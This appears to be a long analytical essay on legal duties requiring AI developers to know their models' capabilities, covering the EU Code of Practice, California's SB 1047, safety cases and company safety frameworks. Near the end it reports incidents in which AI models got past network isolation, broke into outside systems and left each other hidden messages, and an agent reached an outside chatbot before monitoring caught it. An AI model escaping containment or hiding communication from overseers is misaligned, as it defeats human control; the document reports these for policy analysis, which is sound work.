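# AI safety obligations that require knowledge developers cannot obtain about their own models

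## What the duties ask for, and three things developers cannot fully know

Under AI safety laws and codes, companies that develop large AI models have duties to test the models, assess their risks and reduce those risks. Some of these duties require knowledge that no developer has. Sub-Measure 10.4 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) is a clear example. Independent experts wrote the draft to show developers how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. A developer that signed the code would test its models with a "best-in-class" level of effort "to fully elicit the capabilities of a model".

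Eliciting a capability means drawing it out, by asking in the right way or by giving the model what it needs to perform. A developer can find out what a model can do only by trying things, and because there is always something left to try, the developer cannot know that it has finished.

The reason lies in how companies make these models. A general-purpose model can write code, translate, answer chemistry questions and much else, and other companies build it into their products. Engineers set up a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process adjusts the numbers until the function predicts text well. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Because nobody programs the abilities in one at a time, the engineers discover what the finished model can do afterwards. They can inspect every number in it, but nobody knows how to work out a complete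 list of abilities from the numbers. Scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance, allow some forecasting, but a forecast of average performance doesn't show whether the model can do one particular dangerous thing.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

The drafters named fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding, and budgets of computing power and engineering time as the main tools of elicitation. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find a security flaw in a piece of software. A bare question may get a vague answer, and a better-worded prompt may get a plausible guess. With scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it run code, keep notes and try again, the model may find the flaw. The model and its internal numbers are the same in all three cases. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by briefly training the model further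 on similar problems, and may make it find such flaws reliably.

So a test result always depends on both the model and the method. Safety depends on the best performance that any method could reach, since a determined user will look for that method. The tester tries some methods and reports the best result. If the model did not memorise or guess the answers, that result is a lower bound on what it can do.

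A single success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot. If a model in a particular set-up has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success, and a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one. Three hundred failures with one prompt are also weak evidence about how the model would perform with a different prompt, and weaker still about how it would perform with a tool that someone writes next year.

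Testers call the shortfall under-elicitation. Researchers have measured it in particular cases, usually by retesting a model with better methods and getting higher scores. A developer that has just finished testing a new model has no such comparison. To check that it had elicited everything, it would already need to know the most the model can do, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

### What the rules assume a developer can know

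Rules of this kind assume that a developer knows more than its model's capabilities. Under Measure 8 of the same draft, signatories would commit to "continuously and thoroughly identifying systemic risks". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The draft included a non-exhaustive list of six, from offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction to loss of human control and large-scale discrimination. Under Sub-Measure 9.1, signatories would also work out the pathways by which a model could lead to each harm and the probability of the harm occurring through each pathway.

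Even complete knowledge of a model's capabilities would not supply those probabilities, because they also depend on facts outside the model. The sources of risk the drafters list include the number of people using the model, the capacity and willingness of bad actors to misuse it, and how vulnerable society is. A model that can write convincing fraudulent emails poses less risk where banks check payments by telephone, and no test of the model will show whether they do.

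The remaining gap is downstream use, meaning what other companies and people do with the model. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which is binding law, obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the use of" those models. The article does not limit this to uses the developer knows about. Sub-Measure 10.5 of the draft code began with a narrower requirement, that developers test a model inside systems like those in which it "reasonably foreseeably will be used". The same sentence also called for tests in a system that would reveal the model's "maximum potential" to pose systemic risks. Beneath it, the drafters left open the question of how developers could do this if they release their models as open source or sell them to other businesses. Once people have downloaded a model, they run it on their own machines, and the developer may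 never learn what they built.

### Three reasons for not knowing

It matters a great deal, for law, why a developer does not know something.

Often developers don't know more about their models because they haven't made enough effort to find out. A developer may have tested only in English, given evaluators two days and a small computing budget, or skipped fine-tuning because it was expensive. The first draft has several provisions against this, including one that evaluators should get enough time, model access and computing power for rigorous work. A company that skimps in these ways could have known more, and the general limits of science don't excuse it.

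Some things, though, would remain unknown however much developers spent, because the methods for finding them out do not exist yet. No current technique can certify that a large model lacks an ability. The drafters listed as open questions what would make an evaluation "thorough enough" and what the gold standard of scientific rigour in this field should be. These gaps in knowledge may shrink as research advances, so a duty that is unachievable this year could become achievable later.

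Some facts about a model's effects also do not exist before release, because they depend on choices that other people have yet to make, such as which tools they connect, which products they build, or what a criminal group decides to attempt. Laboratory testing cannot find these facts, although a developer can watch for them after release. The first draft of the Code of Practice would have had signatories re-run the relevant evaluations at least every six months while a model was in use. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the final code of July 2025 has developers build safety margins into their decisions to allow for under-elicitation and for capabilities that emerge after the assessment.

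A regulator reading a test report will struggle to tell these causes apart. A careful developer may write "We found no dangerous capability" because there is none or because today's methods missed it, and a careless developer may write the same thing after barely looking. Much of the disagreement over how to word a duty comes from this difficulty. A rule loose enough to spare the careful developer may also excuse the careless one.

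### Duties of result and duties of means

Civil lawyers have terms for part of the problem. Early in the twentieth century, the French jurist Demogue proposed distinguishing the *obligation de résultat*, or duty of result, from the *obligation de moyens*, or duty of means. A person performs a duty of result only if the stated outcome comes about, and a duty of means by making the required effort, whatever the outcome. Lando (2004), in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*, gives the example of a doctor, who fulfills the contract by treating the patient with best efforts, even if the patient is not cured. A professional's best efforts must meet the standards of the profession.

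The two duties also differ in what each side has to prove. Under a duty of result, failure to reach the outcome is itself the breach, and the party who failed has to find an excuse. In practice, according to a commentary by OHADAC, which works to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, national laws have come to presume fault in such cases, so the party in breach must prove that it took care. Under a duty of means, the parties dispute the effort from the start.

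Applying the doctor's rule to AI changes two things. Lando points out that under a duty of best efforts the other party bears the risk of failure. A patient has at least agreed to the treatment, but the people a misused model might harm have not agreed to anything, and many will never have heard of the developer. Doctors also have settled professional standards to meet, which AI testing largely lacks. The code's drafters wrote of the "current immaturity of the industry" when they asked who would be fit to act as an outside evaluator.

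OHADAC notes that common-law countries such as England and the United States had no category called the obligation of means. Their nearest equivalent is reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires the care that a sensible person or firm would take in the same situation. "State of the art" usually demands more, because it refers to the best methods known at the time, even if most firms have not adopted them. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act uses the term for the tools and protocols of model evaluation. "Reasonable assurance", a phrase from early versions of California's failed bill SB 1047, falls somewhere between reasonable care and certainty. A developer can meet its duty to follow the state of the art and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has found.

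Sub-Measure 10.4 can be read as a duty of means or a duty of result, and a company's lawyers have to plan for both. Grammatically, signatories commit to a "best-in-class level" of elicitation, and full elicitation is the purpose of that effort. On this reading, the clause is a duty of means with an ambitious aim. A stricter reader could argue that a developer whose effort leaves capabilities undiscovered has not fulfilled the clause's purpose and is therefore in breach. That would make the clause a duty of result, and nobody can verify whether the result has been achieved.

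### Fuller's argument against impossible laws

The best-known argument against such duties comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969) contains the story of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight different ways. Warner lists them in *Law and Social Order in Lon L. Fuller and F. A. Hayek* (1986). They include making rules that are impossible to follow, secret, retroactive, contradictory or unintelligible. Fuller concluded that a total failure in any of the eight respects results in something that does not deserve to be called a legal system.

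Fuller argued partly from human dignity. In a passage that the law blog Ordinatus reprints as *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, he wrote that ordering a person to do the impossible conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination". This argument applies poorly to a large company. His practical argument applies better, and it also survives the main objection to Fuller. As Warner recounts, the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the eight principles concern efficiency and have no special claim to be called a morality, since even poisoning has its rules of good technique. Even if Hart was right, a rule that nobody can follow is badly made because it cannot guide anyone. Fuller also warned, in discussing gambling, that lawmakers who cannot define the harmful kind may ban every kind and leave the prosecutor to pick out the real offenders. Similarly,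 if every developer is in breach of a duty to elicit fully, the regulator chooses whom to pursue.

Under strict liability, a claimant need prove only that the defendant acted and that the act caused harm, as CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability* explains. It does not matter how careful the defendant was. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example. Fuller held that people should not in general have to answer for injuries that their actions cause by chance, but he made an exception for those who start an enterprise with foreseeable risks that they can reckon in advance as an "actuarial cost". A quarry owner can do this because there have been many blasts and insurers know roughly what they cost. It is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a new AI model, and therefore whether Fuller's exception applies to AI developers.

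Elsewhere in the book, Fuller attacked strict liability for demanding the impossible. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, considers this a slip, because people can almost always avoid strict liability. The person who caused the explosion could have used less dynamite, or none. Gardner thinks the real problem is lack of assurance, since someone who acts has no way to be certain of staying within the law. His point applies closely to AI developers. A company can always avoid breaching a duty about powerful models by not building or releasing one, but if it goes ahead, it cannot be sure that it has complied.

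Gardner adds that this lack of assurance matters less in private lawsuits than in criminal law. In a lawsuit, the loss has already happened, and the injured person bears it if the defendant does not pay. A regulator's fine is closer to a criminal penalty because the money does not compensate anyone who was injured. So a developer might reasonably object to being fined for not knowing something it could not have known, but have a weaker objection to compensating the people its model hurt.

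### Five views of what the law should require

Lawmakers, companies and scholars have drawn five different conclusions from this. Some hold that these duties demand the impossible, and that legislatures should narrow them or not pass them. Others hold that a developer that cannot show its model is safe should not release it, even if its ignorance is honest. A third view is that the law should require the best available testing and risk assessment, and accept that they will miss things. A fourth is that the law should require developers to disclose their plans and findings, and hold them to their promises. A fifth is that developers should pay for the harm their models cause, regardless of what they could have known.

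## The view that model safety duties demand the impossible

People who think that safety duties demand the impossible usually begin by claiming that a general-purpose AI model, like a computer, is neither safe nor dangerous until someone does something with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state this view clearly in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in March 2024. They wrote that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

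An IT department and a thief might both ask a model for the same email telling staff to reset their passwords through a link. The thief's email is harmful because of the page behind the link, which the model never sees, and an adversary can always leave such details out of the request. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a model will lack the information it needs to recognise misuse, so work on the model alone is unlikely to make it safe.

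Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations were about how companies test their models. Others concluded that the law should regulate how models are used. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition objected to a Californian bill because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Regulating uses has an advantage when developers know little about their models, because tests can largely show whether a model is suitable for a specific use. Nobody can list everything a model can do, but a hospital that wants a model to summarise X-ray reports can test it on X-ray reports, and a regulator can decide what error rate is too high.

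Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that no developer can predict every possible use of a model, so penalties for failing to do so will make developers pull back, according to a summary of her essay by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024). Researchers at Caltech made a similar objection in an open letter. Critics said developers would have to prove or guarantee that every possible use was safe, and the Caltech group called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

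The policy writer Dean Ball objected in *SB 1047 is Amended* (Hyperdimensional, August 2024) that the bill "mandates AI safety standards that simply do not exist", which would leave officials and courts to make them up. Ball also asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer.

### What SB 1047 first required

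They were all attacking SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced on February 7, 2024. The knowledge it required of developers changed several times before the legislature passed it in August, so an accurate criticism of one version often did not apply to another.

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and to models of similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to having one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. A hazardous capability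 was one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

The charge of impossibility fits this wording well. Failing to elicit an ability from a model does not show that the model lacks it. Here the developer would have had to rule out abilities in a model that did not exist yet, including any that other people might add later. The word "reasonably" softens this demand but does not remove it. The bill did offer one practical route. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities",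 or than a model that already had a determination. This would have helped only companies behind the frontier.

But a developer that could not make the determination could still have trained and released its model if it took on further duties. These duties, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out in an analysis of the March version, included security against theft, a means of shutting the model down, a written safety protocol, tests after training and reasonable safeguards before release. The developer would have had to hold back only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. It would also have had to send the state a yearly assessment of the risk that its own protocol was insufficient, which suggests that the bill did not assume developers knew everything about their models.

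So most of the impossible requirements in the first bill were conditions for an exemption. The exception was the safety protocol, in which the developer had to name tests and results that would be enough to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. A developer who believed that no test could do this could not have honestly named any.

The drafters handled mistakes more carefully. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its testing. The bill defined a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official or recognised testing bodies, had identified it by the time of release. This is more reasonable than a duty to know everything, because it covers only risks that somebody has identified. But a developer may still have no way to learn of a risk that a rival has found, since the definition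 did not require the findings to be published.

### From excluding a possibility to taking reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 16, changed "shall" to "may", so developers could choose whether to seek a positive safety determination. It also gave the determination a more accurate name, the "limited duty exemption", but kept the same test for getting it. By then, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

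The June 5 amendments to *Senate Bill No. 1047* changed the standard. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than exclude the possibility. The bill had used the phrase since February as a standard for the safety protocol, but the amended version added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

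This is the main reply to the critics, and Brookings points out that the definition was already in the bill when the Caltech letter appeared. It is a good answer to the claim that developers would have to prove their models safe. It is less help to a developer trying to comply, because it makes clear that certainty isn't required but not whether 95% confidence would have been enough, or 70%. The developer also still had to give assurance that a model lacked an ability, and could be wrong about that even after careful testing.

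Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to abolish the exemption. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it without first having the exemption. The complaint about timing was fair, but it was wrong to claim that developers needed the exemption to train a model, since they could always train under the ordinary duties.

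The committee also changed the assurance itself, replacing "hazardous capability" with "unreasonable risk". Developers would have to give reasonable assurance that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. This matters because a company cannot be sure that a model lacks an ability, but it can reduce a risk without that knowledge, for example by restricting who may use the model or by watching for misuse.

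In August the bill's supporters gave up reasonable assurance too. Calvin explained why in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The standard became reasonable care because models can behave in unexpected ways and "not all potential harms could be foreseen". Calvin also conceded that, because testing can be iterative, a developer might not be able to specify its tests before training, so the amended bill required it to record them before release instead.

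The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which the legislature passed on August 29, would have required developers "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer can do well on all four without knowing everything its model can do. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

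Ball objected to this final version. Because a jury could weigh many things besides a developer's safety plan, Ball feared that the bill would in effect impose strict liability. This overstates the problem, because care is no defence under strict liability, while under the bill the court would examine whether the developer had taken care. Ball also warned that users could trick nearly any model into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. But instructions alone were not a critical harm under the bill, since mass casualties or $500 million of damage had to result.

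One clause does partly support Ball's fear. In addition to the duty of care, the final text prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause does not mention what the developer knew or how hard it had looked for the risk. A court might well have read the clause together with the factors for reasonable care, but a developer's lawyers could not have relied on that.

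### Perjury, shutdown and modified models

The perjury clause drew the most alarming claims. Under the February text, a developer that made a positive safety determination had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury, and by April the same penalty applied to the annual certification of compliance. CalChamber (2024) objected in April to criminal liability for statements that required so much certainty. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

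That was not true of any version. As Brookings explains, perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, and an incorrect prediction doesn't qualify. The Chamber's complaint was more reasonable. An officer who understood the limits of testing would have had good reason to hesitate before certifying that the company could exclude a hazardous capability, while a colleague who had never thought about those limits could have signed honestly. A criminal penalty for lying works badly when the person signing must express more confidence than an informed person has. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left in place the ordinary law on giving false documents to public agencies.

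The shutdown duty worried people who publish models for anyone to download, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The February text defined "full shutdown" to cover all copies and derivatives on computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Brookings holds that the early versions unambiguously required only control by the developer, but "a person" could be anyone. The June 5 text was clearer because it named the original developer and operators of computing clusters, and excluded models received under a standard open license.

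Then the Assembly committee's redraft revived some of the confusion. Its definition covered derivatives "controlled by a developer" but also "a covered model", without requiring that the developer control it. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", and their intention was plain, but Li had some basis for objecting to a "kill switch" while that wording stood. The final version added the missing limit, so the duty applied only to models the developer controlled.

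Duties over models that other people have modified were the hardest to defend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that responsibility should pass to whoever fine-tuned a model once that person had used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. Below that level, the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote. They compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the training data. A change in behaviour need not create a dangerous ability, but the original developer would have been responsible for an enormous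 range of possible changes.

The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. The August amendments went further by making anyone who spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, and used enough computing, a developer with their own duties. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes, but only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case.

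Read literally, the final definition of a fine-tuned derivative covered only copies whose fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all fine-tuning by ordinary users. This looks like a drafting slip, and it is hard to reconcile with Calvin's account.

The Chamber also complained, with less justification, that developers would have to monitor all downstream uses to report safety incidents. Even in the February text, the 72-hour reporting deadline began when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that pointed to one.

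### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and that the public might get "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not claim that the bill demanded the impossible.

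The second objection is the argument for regulating uses. The first is a reason to cover more models, if small models may be as dangerous as large ones. Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "safety protocols must be adopted", which is close to what the bill would have required, but he wanted a rule with a better basis in evidence. According to Fortune (2024), he proposed that a group of researchers led by Li work out new guardrails. The following year, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

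### Whether "nobody can prove it safe" means "no duty"

Critics are right that safety cannot be proved. But their conclusion that developers should have no duty follows only if proving safety is the only duty worth imposing, and SB 1047 in its final form is a counterexample. The Caltech researchers called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee safety in every possible use. Their objection does not apply to a requirement to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, keep a record of the tests and protect the model from theft.

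Regulating how models are used does not remove the problem of ignorance either. A hospital knows what it wants a model to do, but it knows less than the developer about how the model was trained and what else it can do. In the disasters that SB 1047 addressed, the user would often be a criminal. Attacking a power grid is already illegal, and someone who plans to do it will not comply with a requirement to submit a risk assessment. Only the developer can take some precautions, such as testing the model before release or guarding its weights (the numbers set during training).

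Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for this, since they thought that fixing the model alone was unlikely to work. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Whether the password email is harmful depends almost entirely on the setting. The setting matters much less for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, because so few people have an innocent reason to ask for them.

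The critics have a stronger case on models that anyone can download. Brookings, although it defends the bill, reports that a determined person can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If no safeguard survives release, keeping a dangerous model private may be the only reasonable care. A developer can comply with that duty but would have to give up open publication, which Ball values for innovation, competition and safety itself. That loss would be a serious objection to the duty even if testing were perfect.

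Ball's case also depends on facts that can change. "I believe public policy should react to known facts," Ball wrote, and in August 2024 Ball saw no proof that models were dangerous enough to justify the bill. Ball promised to reconsider if the evidence changed, and thought that if models became that dangerous and companies still released them openly, a law like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. So Ball did not think the duties impossible in principle. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave a society that waited with no way to reduce the risk.

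Others agree that developers lack this knowledge, but they argue that no one should release a model unless someone can show that it is safe.

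## The view that a developer who cannot show safety should not release

When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether it is released. The developer can release the model if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but must wait if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should bear the burden of showing that their work is safe. A company working on high-risk AI would have to present "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds", and a regulator would set the thresholds. Some of the evidence would be technical, and the rest would concern how the company runs, including its information security and its ability to respond to emergencies.

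The best argument for this rule is that it gives developers a reason to test well. If a regulator must prove danger, it has to rely largely on evidence from the developer, which has the model, the engineers and the test records. A company that tests less therefore leaves less evidence against itself. If the developer must show safety instead, poor testing hurts the company because it has no evidence that its model is safe. A careless developer can still write that it found no dangerous capability, but that statement alone is no longer enough to get its model released.

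Another argument for this view is that a disaster could cost far more than a delay. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost its developer and users $1 billion, and that the disaster people fear would do $500 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk from a new model that finely, so a serious doubt may be reason enough to wait. But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to test the model further, build safeguards or prepare for misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies should pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

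Drug regulation is a familiar precedent. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug made with a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. No law required the company to check whether the mixture was toxic. From 1938 manufacturers had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. Since 1962 they have had to show that the drug works as well, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

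The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use, without requiring proof that the drug is harmless, and keeps monitoring it after approval. Manufacturers can also quantify the risk. If none of 3,000 patients who take a drug has a certain reaction, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients would have it. AI developers cannot make the same calculation for misuse, because attackers, unlike patients, look for whatever the testers missed. A general-purpose model also has no single stated use, so a regulator has no definite benefit to weigh against the risk.

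### How a safety case deals with missing knowledge

Engineers in other dangerous industries often show that a system is safe enough for a stated use by writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes what a case for an advanced AI model would need. The case must conclude that the system is safe enough, so a developer that shows only that it used state-of-the-art tests has not made a safety case. This makes the requirement stricter than an ordinary duty of means.

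Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its own website but cannot tell whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It begins with a claim narrow enough to argue about, namely that offering this model on this website, behind these filters, keeps the risk of a biological attack below the regulator's threshold. The developer assumes that the model could help and argues that the filters will stop people from getting that help.

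The developer then presents its evidence, which might be that paid experts spent 2,000 hours attacking the filters and obtained nothing useful. The developer has to explain why that result supports the claim, and the explanation depends on assumptions, including that the experts were about as skilled and persistent as real attackers and that nobody will steal the model's weights and run it without the filters. In a safety case, the developer writes down these gaps in its knowledge, which a test report could omit, so a reviewer can challenge them.

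The developer also states the conditions under which the argument holds. If someone publishes a way around the filters, or the developer decides to let people download the model, the argument no longer holds, and the developer has to restrict the model or make a new case.

A developer cannot list an assumption in a safety case if nobody has thought of it. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the models reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also wrote files to that service, which let supposedly isolated agents leave each other messages. A safety case for the test would almost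 certainly have assumed that the models could not get online, and a reviewer might easily have accepted this without asking about the package service.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, could continue. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and that the training team must answer it. Each of the senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. The company must also be ready to pause all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would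 be hard.

### What companies did when they could not rule a danger out

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the model had improved so much at the relevant tasks that Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters against help with such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

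Opus 4 still reached the public, and most users would not have noticed the precaution. Nobody outside the company can say whether it was necessary.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Models at the next level, Critical, also require safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release them.

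In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a model called Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to 日本時事新聞. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to these decisions. Two weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company that waited for this confirmation would have acted several weeks later.

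OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use by staff and release to the public as separate stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. The model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before staff use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's code.

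Two of these safeguards were tested on September 20, when an AI agent in training exploited a mistake in a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The isolation failed, but the monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

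Companies imposed these rules on themselves and can remove them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features of such policies, commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards are ready. Anthropic had one of the firmest such commitments and gave up most of it in February 2026. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards were not ready, although it kept a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

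Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. This last reason supports a legal burden that binds every developer, but a regulator would have as much trouble with the first as Anthropic did.

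The company has still voluntarily delayed training since then. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had prompted the delay.

### Proposals for a power to block training or release

Amodei announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on what the law should require. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but proposed five elements for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started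 using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI, and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The government would be able to block releases, internal training and internal use if these presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

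This is a large power, but it leaves open who has the burden of proof. Amodei leans towards putting it on officials, since he writes of developers being willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Wasil and colleagues think a developer should hold a model back until somebody has shown that it is safe.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft law that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Under a rule like that, the government would have to show that a risk was both imminent and catastrophic, which it could rarely do for a model with unknown abilities. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators had their own draft in September, which combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden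 state AI laws.

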